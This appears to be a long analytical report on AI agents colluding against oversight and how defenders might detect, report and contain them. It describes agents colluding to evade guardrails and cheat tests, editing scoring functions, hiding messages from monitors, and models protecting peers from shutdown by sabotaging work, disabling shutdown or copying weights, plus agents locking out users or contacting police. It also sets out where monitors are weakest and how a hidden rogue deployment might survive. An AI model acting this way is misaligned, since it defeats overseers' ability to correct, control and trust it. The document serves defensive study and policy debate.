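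The company Emergence AI ran eight simulations with leading models and found that agents could easily team up to evade safety restrictions (Angelo, 2026, *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*). The simulations can show that such collusion is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. The choice of model probably matters too, since results varied widely across the company's earlier simulated societies, each run by a different model (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*).

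### Which kind of collusion is likelier now

Open but unwatched channels look like a greater threat at present than hidden codes. On the DSE Wiki and the July message board, large numbers of agents colluded in plain language, and newcomers could join by reading what others had written. A hidden code is less convenient for a large group because each new member has to learn it without anyone else noticing. Also, in the best-known demonstrations of steganography, researchers asked the agents to use it.

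Known incidents are a biased sample, however, because a successful hidden code would leave nothing obvious to find, unlike 18,000 public messages. Hidden collusion may also become more common as developers read more of what agents write, since Motwani and colleagues argue that better monitoring of open channels makes hidden ones more attractive. Monitoring open channels is still worthwhile, because colluders that have to hide their messages can usually say less and recruit fewer peers.

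The two threats also call for different tools. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to published examples of uninstructed collusion, it scored 0.50, while a simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Developers should therefore make sure something reads every channel before they invest in more sophisticated detectors.

### What honest agents lose when channels close

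Stopping agents from talking to one another to prevent collusion would also stop honest agents from sharing warnings, so each would have to discover problems for itself. Doug could warn Mira about a manipulative researcher because both posted in a shared channel, and in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents cut cheating by more than half.

Isolation can also favour the deviants when it fails. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart in July, and those that got around the restriction were mostly looking for ways to cheat. The honest agents stayed isolated and couldn't warn anyone, while the deviants were in contact with many others. Agents also tend to improvise a channel when they don't have one, which Clark gives as a reason to provide one. Agents that want to hide won't be drawn to an official channel, but it lets honest agents warn one another, and the developer can then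 treat any other contact between agents as a reason to investigate.

Channel design also matters. If ten agents can all message one another privately, they have 45 two-way channels, and any two colluders can plan unseen. If all messages go to a single shared log, the other eight agents can see what the two write. Nakamura and colleagues recommend preserving ways for agents to check one another's claims, auditing private channels, and comparing important claims with shared records. They tested audits and claim checks, and both significantly reduced collusion.

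Fixed message formats would also help. Ghanem argues that tools leave less room for hidden messages if they accept only structured inputs, and Xu, Ounis and colleagues found that a stricter format made corrupted explanations easier to detect. But an honest warning may not fit the format. An agent that can report only "passed" or "failed" cannot report that another agent changed the test. A developer could keep one free-text field for concerns and have a monitor read every entry. This would leave some room for hidden messages, but far less than if agents could write freely everywhere.

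The deviant agent can also read any warning posted in a shared channel, however well the warning is formatted, and may then destroy evidence or accuse the agent that posted it. Honest agents therefore need a private way to report to someone outside the team, as well as the shared channel. If the private channel leads only to a person or a trusted monitor, colluders can't use it to plan with each other.

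## Reporting channels and the incentive to use them

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face saw no way to reach a human. Two public hotlines now give agents a way to do so. Whether agents will use them depends partly on what they stand to lose by reporting, and partly on how their training and instructions lead them to treat misconduct.

### Two hotlines for agents

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, runs the AI Contact Hotline, which is only for AI models. He asks people to contact him some other way. On 16 September, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) presented both hotlines as new, but MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) had described Greenblatt's three weeks earlier.

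The hotline works even for agents with very limited internet access. As Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d’autres IA* (2026) explains, it relies on GET requests, the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page. An agent sends its report by writing it into the address of the page it requests. Developers who restrict an agent's network access often allow only GET requests. OpenAI's agents used the same method to post on the DSE Wiki, so a network that allows reports to be sent this way can also leak private data.

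According to MINT Research, the hotline accepts messages and files and gives the agent a private link to its thread. The agent doesn't have to prove who it is and can encrypt what it sends, though the time and filenames stay visible. Greenblatt plans to keep submissions indefinitely, and the service has not had a professional security audit.

The other hotline, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access. An agent can send a report with a one-line command, without a browser or an email address. People can use it too, and reports can be made public. Begeek names no operator for the service, which is a drawback because a company whose data might appear in a report would want to know who will read it.

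Published accounts give no figures for how many agents have used either hotline. Agents do sometimes email strangers. The security expert Bruce Schneier published two such emails, which he called "vaguely coherent", in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). One sender described itself as a Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It had set up its own mail server and wanted to tell him what it had learned about identity checks. Schneier suspects that agents learn from their training data to write to him about security problems. If so, future models might learn to contact a hotline that people often mention online, but the hotline would also receive many messages unrelated to misconduct.

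Neither hotline can stop a deviant directly. Greenblatt has no power over another company's agents, so he would have to work out which company ran them and persuade it to act on an anonymous message. Still, a short message naming the sender's operator and its test could have helped in July, while nobody knew whose agents were responsible.

### Why each agent may leave it to another

A successful report benefits the whole population of agents and the people they work for, but only the reporting agent takes effort away from its own task and risks having its run shut down as a result. Economists call a benefit that everyone shares, no matter who provides it, a public good.

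In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied how people behave in this position. They put students in groups of four and gave each 20 units of money to keep or invest in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 to each member, so the group received 1.6 but the investor got back only 0.4. If all four invested everything, each finished with 32 units. If one kept all 20 and the other three invested everything, the free rider finished with 44 and the others with 24.

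In some rounds, members could punish one another after contributing. One point of punishment cost the punisher one unit and the target three. Because the groups changed every round, a punisher couldn't benefit if the target behaved better later. Even so, 84% of the students punished someone at least once. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't.

But punishment is also a public good. A member who contributes and leaves the punishing to others does better than one who does both, which is called the second-order free-rider problem. An agent that refuses to cheat but leaves the reporting to its peers is free riding in the same way. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished free riders anyway, largely out of anger, and a developer can't assume that agents have an equivalent motive.

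A numerical example shows what an agent would need instead. Suppose an agent values finishing its own task at 100 points and stopping a deviant peer at 30. Writing a report uses up effort worth 2 points. The agent also sees a 10% chance that the report will end its own run, which adds an expected cost of 10 points. It reports only if

chance of being heard × value of the outcome > cost.

Here the value is 30 and the cost is 12, so the agent reports only if the chance of a response is above 40%. It doesn't report on a board that no person reads. If half of all reports get a response, the expected value is 15, which exceeds the cost, so the agent reports. If the developer guarantees that reporting never ends the reporter's run, the cost falls to 2 and a 7% chance is enough.

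Other witnesses weaken the incentive, because a report adds nothing if someone has already acted on another one. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Say N agents see the misconduct, each reports with probability s, and each report has a chance p of being heard. An agent is indifferent between reporting and staying silent when

(1 − sp)ᴺ⁻¹ × p × v = c,

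where v is the value of the outcome and c is the cost. The first term is the chance that none of the other reports gets through. If reporting is worthwhile even when all the others report, then everyone does. The table uses p = 50% and v = 30.

| Agents that saw the misconduct | Chance that someone is heard if a report costs 12 | Chance that someone is heard if a report costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
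| 2 | 36% | 75% |
| 10 | 22% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 87% |

At the higher cost of reporting, a report is more likely to get through with one witness than with a thousand, because each of the thousand relies on the others to report. Lowering the cost therefore helps far more than adding witnesses. The table's figures also depend on reports succeeding or failing independently. If nobody reads the inbox, they all fail, as DeepMind's objectors found when they complained through a tool meant for bugs and grievances.

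### How far trained agents fit the model

An AI agent has no salary or career to protect. It weighs unfinished work or a spent budget against reporting only if its training or instructions have led it to, so a developer can change every factor in the decision. The developer can stop counting the effort of a report against the agent's budget, train the agent to care more about misconduct, and make sure that someone responds to reports.

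There is some evidence that agents respond to such changes. Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged misconduct and recorded whether agents told outsiders, such as regulators, without being asked to. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported less when their task was more complex, or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. They reported much more when their instructions encouraged them to act morally.

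The cost model predicts the effect of complexity, but a simpler explanation is that an agent with a complicated task may pay less attention to anything else. The workflow result also suggests that agents tend to take the most obvious course of action. If so, a developer might get more reports by making "tell the duty engineer" a step in the workflow than by adjusting rewards.

The wording of the instructions can also affect how far an agent goes. In tests described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the model had command-line access, was told to take initiative and discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. It sometimes locked the users out of systems, or emailed journalists and the police. Newer models seem to do this in narrower circumstances. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favour of giving agents reporting channels, quotes the later card for Claude Opus 4.7, in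 which Anthropic saw whistleblowing only when the model worked inside an organisation that was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic still calls the behaviour unintended and advises against giving these models powerful tools where they may find apparent evidence of grave institutional wrongdoing.

Those tests mostly concern human misconduct, and agents may treat their peers differently. The evidence about peers varies widely. Most of the DeepMind agents objected once they knew about the cheat, but none of the Hugging Face attackers tried to alert a person. The cost model explains little of the attackers' silence, because hardly any of them weighed the downsides of reporting.

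Training also undermines the assumption that witnesses decide separately. Ten copies of one model share a temperament, unlike ten people who see a theft. If the model nearly always reports what it sees, the volunteer's dilemma disappears, and the developer instead has to deal with ten reports about one event. If the model has no tendency to report, adding more copies won't help. A developer should therefore test whether a model reports when it has evidence that other agents saw the same event. A test with a single witness won't show whether the model relies on others to report.

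### Shielding a peer from shutdown

A report may lead to a peer's shutdown, and some models act as though they want to avoid that. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly. The models learned about their past dealings with that peer but had no instructions to protect it. In some runs they deliberately made errors in their work, disabled the shutdown process, or copied the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere. The tendency was stronger when the peer had been cooperative, but some models protected uncooperative peers too.

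In the numerical example, suppose the agent values its peer's survival at 5 points. Reporting would then lose it 7 points instead of 2, so it would need a 23% chance of being heard instead of 7%. An agent with this tendency would also be least willing to report a deviant that had been helpful to it. Most of the peers on the July message board would have looked very cooperative.

These scenarios were artificial, and a description of a friendly peer may prompt a model to play a loyal colleague. Loyalty is also not the rule among agents, since Anthropic's three copies of one model readily killed one another's processes when their orders conflicted. A developer can also encourage reporting by having reports lead to a pause and a review rather than deletion. An agent that wants to protect its peer would then have less reason to stay silent, and a mistaken report would do less harm.

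### Mistaken reports

Agents strongly inclined to report will sometimes misread innocent events. HelixCipher's *When AI Tries to contact the FBI* describes a Claude agent that ran office vending machines for Anthropic. When a $2 charge kept appearing on its account, the agent drafted an urgent message to the FBI's cybercrime division. The message never went out, but an agent with its own email account and no one reviewing its drafts could have sent it.

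In a large population, even careful agents could produce more accusations than people can read. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per project of wrongly reporting each colleague whose work it can see. A team of ten honest agents has 90 pairs of accuser and accused, so it produces about one false report every eleven projects. If a thousand agents can all see one another's work, there are 999,000 pairs and about a thousand false reports per project. If each of the thousand sees the work of only nine others, there are about nine false reports per project. A developer can keep the number of reports manageable by assigning each agent a few colleagues to check, although a deviant would then have fewer potential witnesses.

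*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that agents investigate before they report. In one example, an agent notices that someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases, with the explanation "remove flaky tests". This could be sabotage. The agent checks the history and finds that two senior engineers approved the change, that a ticket documents the unreliable tests, and that better ones have replaced them. It files no report but keeps a note of what it found. This seems sensible, but the saboteur in the Codex experiment also supplied documentation when the auditor asked for it. The engineers' approvals are stronger evidence because they came from people other than the one who made the change.

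A developer can also train agents to report at a chosen level of confidence. If a confirmed report earns R points and a false one loses F, reporting pays when the agent's confidence is above

F / (R + F).

With a reward of 1 for a correct report and a penalty of 4 for a wrong one, the agent should report only when it is more than 80% sure. Reducing the penalty to 0.25 lowers that threshold to 20%, which suits a report that only leads someone to look at a log. The 80% threshold is better suited to a report that immediately suspends a peer. An agent could also earn the reward by provoking or inventing misconduct, so the developer should count a report as confirmed only on evidence that the reporter couldn't have created.

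Human review matters most before anyone takes a step that is hard to undo. The reviewer will often know things that the agent doesn't, such as an unwritten agreement to switch off a test for a day. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes incident reporting that both agents and people can use, along with rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. A reviewer who can reverse both a suspension and the suspect's latest changes can more safely act on a report early, when the evidence is weaker.

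### Inside or outside the company

Even an accurate report to an outsider can do harm. An agent may attach customer records to prove that a peer is stealing them. An outside hotline then holds private data, possibly unencrypted and indefinitely. The hotline may also be unable to tell a real incident from a staged test without asking the company.

An internal channel avoids much of this, and its staff can inspect the logs and revoke access. *AIs as Whistleblowers* recommends one that bypasses the agent's own user. In its main example, an agent is improving a training pipeline when it discovers that an outside account can reach unreleased models. It traces the change to its user, who has also switched off the alerts for unauthorised access. Raising the matter with the user would warn the person responsible.

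According to the essay, such reports will probably be most useful against human wrongdoers, at least for now, because a company can inspect and correct a misaligned AI directly unless the AI can detect and resist correction. But a company can correct an agent only after someone has noticed the problem, and in July a single internal report might have led OpenAI to act sooner. The essay's more convincing point is that good monitoring may already catch what an agent would report. Reports add most when the monitors aren't running, as they weren't on OpenAI's tests, or when someone has compromised them.

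Internal channels can fail if whoever runs them is involved in the misconduct, as the cheating organisation was in *Guardrails Between Agents*. *AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open whether an agent should go outside the company if the internal channel is compromised and no official alternative exists. Letting each agent decide this for itself would be risky, since a deviant could easily persuade a peer that the channel was corrupt. A company could instead name an outside body in advance and let it read the internal inbox under a confidentiality agreement. Agents would then need only one address, and the company couldn't quietly ignore reports sent there.

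Companies may also start reporting to one another. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, that would require participating companies to disclose certain incidents involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. A company that expected to disclose incidents would have more reason to read its agents' reports, and the records would help reviewers check them, though the proposal would not give agents a channel of their own.

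### Reports as a weapon

A deviant agent can also use the reporting channel to get rid of honest peers. People have done something similar in public-goods experiments. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran these experiments in 16 cities and found that in some, such as Athens and Muscat, players often punished members who had contributed more than the punisher had. Some of this was probably revenge for earlier punishment. A deviant agent would have a more practical motive, because removing honest peers leaves fewer witnesses.

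Suspending agents based on the number of complaints against them is a poor defence. If a team of 100 suspends any agent that three others have reported, three colluders can remove the other 97 one at a time. Honest agents may find it harder to collect three complaints, since often only one of them has seen what the deviant did. Reviewers should therefore weigh an accusation by the evidence it gives them to check, however many agents repeat it.

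The security company Enkrypt AI applies a rule of this kind to public reports. It accepts an incident into its *Agent Incident Registry* only if its staff can retrieve a source containing a sentence that confirms what happened. It quarantines anything it can't verify and leaves it out of the count. Inside a company, the equivalent of that source would be a pointer to a particular entry in a log that neither the accuser nor the accused can edit. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need structured information about incidents, including activity logs and details of the tools an agent used. If a company doesn't keep these records, a reviewer may have only the agents' conflicting accounts.

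A strict evidence rule will exclude some true reports. For example, an agent may notice that a colleague always goes quiet before an inspection but be unable to cite any single log entry as evidence. Quarantining such a report is better than deleting it, because a later report might supply the missing evidence.

Reputation systems can also give more weight to accusations from agents whose earlier reports proved correct. A simple estimate of reliability is (confirmed reports + 1) / (all reports + 2). A newcomer starts at 50%, and an agent with nine confirmed reports out of ten scores 83%. However, a patient deviant could build a high score by reporting real but trivial faults, then use it to make one damaging false accusation more credible. Reviewers should therefore look at reports from high-scoring agents sooner, but still check them.

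Reputation also requires identities that are hard to discard. Harper's *Bulletin live* describes a public message board where each agent proves its identity with a signing key. Before a new key can post, the agent has to solve a puzzle that takes about a million attempts (2²⁰). This discourages throwaway accounts only slightly, because a computer that makes ten million attempts a second could create a thousand identities in under two minutes. A company can limit this better among its own agents by issuing the identities itself.

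It is less clear what an agent's reputation should attach to. Many agents exist for only a few hours, which is too short to build a record. If all copies of a model share one score, a single deviant copy can discredit the honest ones or exploit the trust they have earned. Attaching the score to a combination of model, instructions and operator might work better, though one compromised agent with the same combination could still mislead others. NYU Shanghai's *The Good, the Bad, and the Undecided*, a research project on groups of AI agents, is testing both reputation systems and peer reporting in large simulations but has not yet published results.

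The mathematician Lionel Levine objects to training agents to watch one another because, as Begeek reports, he fears it will teach them bad norms and lead towards an automated surveillance state. He would rather show them examples of good cooperation. The chemistry-laboratory experiments partly support him, since agents instructed to be suspicious turned down many harmless requests. But the agents on the July message board cooperated very well, and most of them did so to attack a company. Agents probably need to learn both how to help a colleague and when to stop. Training them to report specific, serious acts, such as using stolen credentials, would require much less mutual suspicion than asking them to look for anything unusual.

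## Whether defenders can stop a deviant before it does lasting harm

A report of misconduct is useful only if someone acts on it before the deviant has finished. Most harmful projects take many steps, and each step gives peers, monitors and people another chance to notice. The defenders succeed if they cut off the deviant's access before it does something irreversible.

### The odds over 300 steps

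Suppose a deviant has to complete n steps, and the defenders have a chance p of noticing each one. The chance that it finishes unseen is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If defenders have a 1% chance of noticing something at each step of a 300-step project, the deviant finishes unseen about 5% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that rises to about 74%. The defenders have an even chance of noticing something within 69 steps at the higher rate, but would need 693 steps at the lower rate, more than twice the length of the project.

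The defenders also need time to respond. If the deviant completes r more steps between the alarm and the loss of its access, only an alarm in the first n − r steps comes early enough. The chance of stopping it is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

The table applies this to a deviant that takes one step a minute and so needs five hours.

| Time from alarm to loss of access | Stopped in time at 1% per step | Stopped in time at 0.1% per step |
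|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 93% | 24% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 45% | 6% |
| 5 hours or more | 0% | 0% |

A half-hour delay hardly matters here, but a five-hour delay makes detection useless. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the decisive alert. The company's newer 30-minute limit for dismissing serious alarms would place the company in the second row. But accomplices can reduce the time a deviant needs. If ten agents can each do a tenth of the steps at the same time, the project takes half an hour instead of five hours, and a 30-minute response is too slow.

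In the table, all the harm happens at the last step. But a deviant that copies customer records does some harm with each one, so a late alarm can still protect the records not yet copied.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula treats the chances of noticing each step as independent, which they rarely are. Suppose a company's monitors notice 2% of steps on half its machines, and the other half has no monitors. The average is 1% per step, but a deviant that works only on an unmonitored machine always finishes unseen. If it is equally likely to work on either half, its chance of finishing unseen is about 50%, ten times what the formula gives for the average. A deviant that knows which machines have no monitors will do better still. A developer therefore needs to know where detection is weakest, as well as the average.

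The formula also holds only if every alarm stops the deviant. If staff wrongly dismiss half of the alarms, the chance of stopping the deviant falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and it finishes 22% of the time. OpenAI's staff had an alert in June and let the run continue.

Some kinds of dependence help the defenders. One odd login may mean nothing, but a second from the same account may prompt someone to look up the first, so later steps can be riskier for the deviant than earlier ones. Dependence can also help when there are several deviants. If 20 deviants each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. But catching the first could lead investigators to the others, provided they don't treat it as an isolated case.

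### Why optimists expect the defenders to win

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that well-behaved AIs will take down badly behaved ones, much as the police deal with criminals. Most people and companies want AI that does what they ask, so on this view good systems will outnumber bad ones and have more computing power. He also expects developers to build guardrails into their systems, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*.

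In a mostly aligned population, the defenders also have legitimate access and logs. An aligned agent can open the code repository with its own password, while a deviant has to obtain any extra access without attracting attention. The deviant's actions leave records, and if several agents or machines hold copies, it has to alter every copy consistently to hide them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more weight on which technologies people choose to develop. His programme, d/acc, aims to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as more secure software. The "d" stands for both "defensive" and "decentralised". He has objected to forecasts in which an attacker gains superhuman tools while everyone else's defences barely change. In the race model, better defences can force the deviant to take more steps or make each step easier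 to notice. Doubling the number of steps to 600 cuts the chance of finishing unseen from 5% to 0.2% at the higher rate of detection, but only from 74% to 55% at the lower one.

The engineer Eric Drexler addresses the objection that advanced AIs would join forces. He argues that collusion becomes harder when there are many systems with different histories and objectives, when they can communicate only through limited channels, and when one defector can ruin the plan. It is also harder when each system makes a single decision and knows little about the wider situation. Developers often have other reasons to want these features, since a varied group of systems with independent critics tends to give better answers.

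Drexler claims only that some arrangements of many systems can prevent collusion, so they shouldn't all be dismissed. An example of a group that colluded therefore doesn't refute him, and the July message board broke nearly all of his conditions. Almost all the attackers ran on one model, they could talk freely and see one another's results, and an agent that refused to help couldn't spoil the plan. The harder question is whether companies will accept his conditions. He was mainly discussing systems that answer questions, and a company that wants agents to work together for days will be reluctant to limit their memory and communication.

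His condition about defectors also shows why a larger population is not automatically safer. Suppose a deviant's plan needs five helpers, and each agent has an independent 10% chance of being willing to help. A population of ten has a 0.2% chance of containing enough helpers, while a population of 100 has a 98% chance. Suppose instead that a single objection stops the plan, and each agent has an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet. Ten agents all keep quiet 35% of the time, and 100 agents almost never do. A larger population therefore helps the defenders when one objection can stop the plan, but helps the deviant when it can ignore objections.

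### Why sceptics expect them to lose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks people could not keep very capable AI systems from working together. If 20 systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, he expects them to find a way to cooperate, even if they have different goals.

A simple game shows why two AIs with completely different goals might still cooperate against humans. Each values getting its own way at 1 and anything else at 0. If they cooperate, they escape human control and a coin toss decides which of them gets its way, so each expects 0.5. If either informs on the other, people switch both off and each gets 0, so both prefer to cooperate. They would be indifferent only if their goals were exact opposites, so that the other's victory was worth −1 and the coin toss was worth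 0 on average.

The result depends on what people offer an informer. If they keep it running and give it something it values at 0.6, it does better by informing than by taking the coin toss. Yudkowsky would reply that very capable systems could predict one another well enough to make a reliable bargain, and that people couldn't join the bargain because they don't understand the systems well enough.

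Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against a mostly aligned population, because it assumes that all the systems want something other than what people want. An aligned agent gains nothing from a deviant's success and needs no reward for reporting it. Yudkowsky answers that a developer who could build one AI it knew would cooperate with people wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several. But a developer may be fairly confident in each agent without being certain, and then a check by another agent is valuable, as long as the agents don't all share the same flaw.

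Yudkowsky also thinks it is inherently dangerous to build AIs that spy on one another, since they have to learn to think about deception. He accepts that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asks how those systems would protect the world from stronger ones that arrive six months later. Drexler answers that they could strengthen the world's defences in the meantime. In his view, defenders can move first, commit far more resources, and have AI systems plan attacks in exercises so that people can fix the weak points. They therefore disagree partly about whether defenders will use that time.

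Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, bases her concern on agents that already exist. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". Agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motives, they will try hard to find holes in the security. She expects that by early 2027 leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden group inside their own developer and keep it running. As the company hands over more of its work, the group might recruit newer models and weaken the systems people use to find it. Some of the models that LeCun counts on as reinforcements would then be working for the hidden group.

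Cotra thinks the July attack was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier, when single agents edited tests, to a takeover that begins inside an AI company. She is judging a trend from very few events, and other investigators might place them differently. The July agents also concentrated on fooling an automated scorer, so the attack is limited evidence of how well they could have hidden from people. But her forecast requires only that agents become more capable and have a reason to direct the same effort at human investigators, not that they develop new motives. She wants common standards that remove the motive to cheat on tests, which would help however good the defences are.

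### Whether a hidden group could survive a search

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined a less extreme form of this scenario: a rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In a later summary, METR (2026) says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

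Size may matter so much because larger groups leave more traces. In the race model, a small group whose traces give the company a 2% chance of noticing it each day has an 82% chance of lasting ten days unseen. A group that leaves ten times as many independent traces has only a 13% chance. A large deployment also needs more computing power, and whoever pays for it may notice the extra use.

METR's finding is good evidence for the optimists, because unusually deep access let METR state it without the caveats that earlier projects needed. But the finding applies only once a company is looking. In July, OpenAI's agents operated for days while nobody was searching for them, and the company stopped them only after it began a serious effort. These events fit METR's finding, but they also show how much harm agents can do before an active investigation begins.

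The finding also goes out of date quickly. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months, and developers have since released much more capable models. Cotra works at METR, and her forecast is compatible with its report because the report describes agents of early 2026 and her forecast is about those of early 2027.

### Attacks that good practice would stop

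Criminals' use of AI agents to attack ordinary organisations provides another test. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) covers an assessment that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 24 November. The attackers' agents were fast, cheap and persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC concluded that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents' activity was also conspicuous enough for defenders to detect easily, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

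This supports Buterin's view that people can do a lot by improving defences, and much of the necessary technology already exists. But the NCSC can count only attacks that someone noticed, so its sample probably leaves out the ones that are hardest to detect. Many organisations also neglect good practice. One of the tools was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

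Good practice for a company that runs agents would include replacing exposed passwords and limiting what each agent can reach. These measures work even if no agent correctly judges another's intentions. They give less protection against a deviant agent in the company's own team, which is an insider with legitimate access from the start. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people can still contribute, such as insider threats.

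Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, doubts that defenders can use AI as freely as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) explains that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt may have few consequences. A defender's agent often gets no clear sign of success, and it works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

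Chismon's argument seriously challenges LeCun's. Defenders may have more agents and computing power, but their response may take hours if each action has to wait for a person. The NCSC is building a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks, but Chismon says making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem.

### The race to patch software

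Defenders face another race when someone finds a flaw in widely used software. Every website that runs the software stays vulnerable until its owner installs a fix, and attackers try to build a working attack before then.

Finding a flaw first gives defenders only a temporary advantage, and if attackers speed up, site owners have to speed up just as much. In an invented example, half of the remaining vulnerable sites install the fix each day. If attackers need two days to build a working attack, 25% of the sites are still vulnerable when it is ready. If AI cuts that time to six hours, 84% are still vulnerable. To get back to 25%, half of the remaining sites would have to install the fix every three hours.

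Owners who can't install a fix in time can temporarily limit access to their sites. This inconveniences visitors, but it is easy to reverse.

In early November 2026, the record was fairly encouraging for defenders. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in the core of the widely used operating system in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. The NCSC had warned in an earlier assessment that system owners "already face a race", and AI seems to have sped up both sides.

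Patching software is simpler than containing a deviant agent. Site owners have full control of their own sites and can install a fix without deciding whether anyone is acting in bad faith. An agent that suspects another agent often has no ready-made fix and no authority to apply one.

### How far ahead the deviant is

The advantages that optimists cite shrink if the deviant is much more capable than its peers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test by Britain's AI Security Institute on a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), 23 runs succeeded and all three models came out between July and November 2026, so this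 gap in capability emerged within a few months.

Having more computing power also helps defenders less than it may seem. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, while the AI analysis of the July attack cost about $300 per transcript. The two tasks are very different, but the comparison suggests that defenders may need far more computing power than a deviant to keep up.

The AISI test doesn't show that containment would fail. No defenders were watching the network, so the results don't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than it intended. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, although it now believes the latest models could perhaps compromise some British companies' networks. Its response, *A major step change in AI's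 offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), tells all organisations that their risks have changed.

A weaker agent can sometimes catch a stronger one misbehaving. It may notice that the stronger agent has logged into the payroll server even if it cannot tell how. In Hall and Thompson's test, even the small model GPT-5 nano detected that o3 had cheated by editing its own scoring function. The gap in ability probably matters more when the weaker agent has to judge something subtle, such as whether a complicated change improves the code or introduces a hidden fault.

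Whether the gap favours the defenders also depends on where the deviant comes from. KBY Technologies reports that open models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the best ones, so a company with access to the best has an advantage over an outsider that relies on open ones. The NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, which gives defenders limited time to prepare. Inside an AI company, the deviant may itself run on the newest model, as most of the July attackers did. Its peers can then be equally capable copies that share its blind spots, or older models that differ more from it but understand less. A developer would probably do best to use both, along with simple checks such as an alert when an agent uses another agent's password.

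### Harm that nobody can undo

Engineers can replace a stolen password and restore damaged code, but they can't retrieve private data once it has spread. Defenders therefore need to stop the deviant before its first irreversible step, which a developer can often postpone. If the response takes four hours, the defenders in the earlier example stop the deviant 45% of the time at the higher detection rate. If the system holds every large payment and outgoing data transfer for four hours, and the deviant's last step is one of these, the figure returns to about 95%. At the lower detection rate it rises only to 26%, because a delay doesn't help much if nobody notices the deviant.

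Delays also inconvenience honest agents, so they are best reserved for the few actions that could do permanent damage. The same reasoning can guide which powers to give peers. The criteria in the NCSC's framework for automated defence include how far an action reaches and whether someone can reverse it. By these criteria, letting an agent pause a peer for 30 minutes is fairly safe, since a mistaken pause wastes only half an hour. It would be unsafe to let the agent delete the peer's files, especially since copies of one model have mistaken one another for saboteurs.

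Optimists and sceptics also tend to have different harms in mind. After an ordinary break-in, a company can repair the damage and improve its defences, so stopping 95% of attempts may be quite good. Yudkowsky worries about a failure that leaves nobody able to try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and nothing else changes, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% after 14 attempts. To prevent that kind of harm, defenders have to improve faster than attempts accumulate, or keep most attempts from being made.

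### Who can cut off access

LeCun's comparison with the police leaves out the authority that makes the police effective. Having many aligned agents makes it easier to notice and investigate a deviant, but they can't contain it if none of them can revoke its access. A deviant with administrator rights may be able to revoke theirs.

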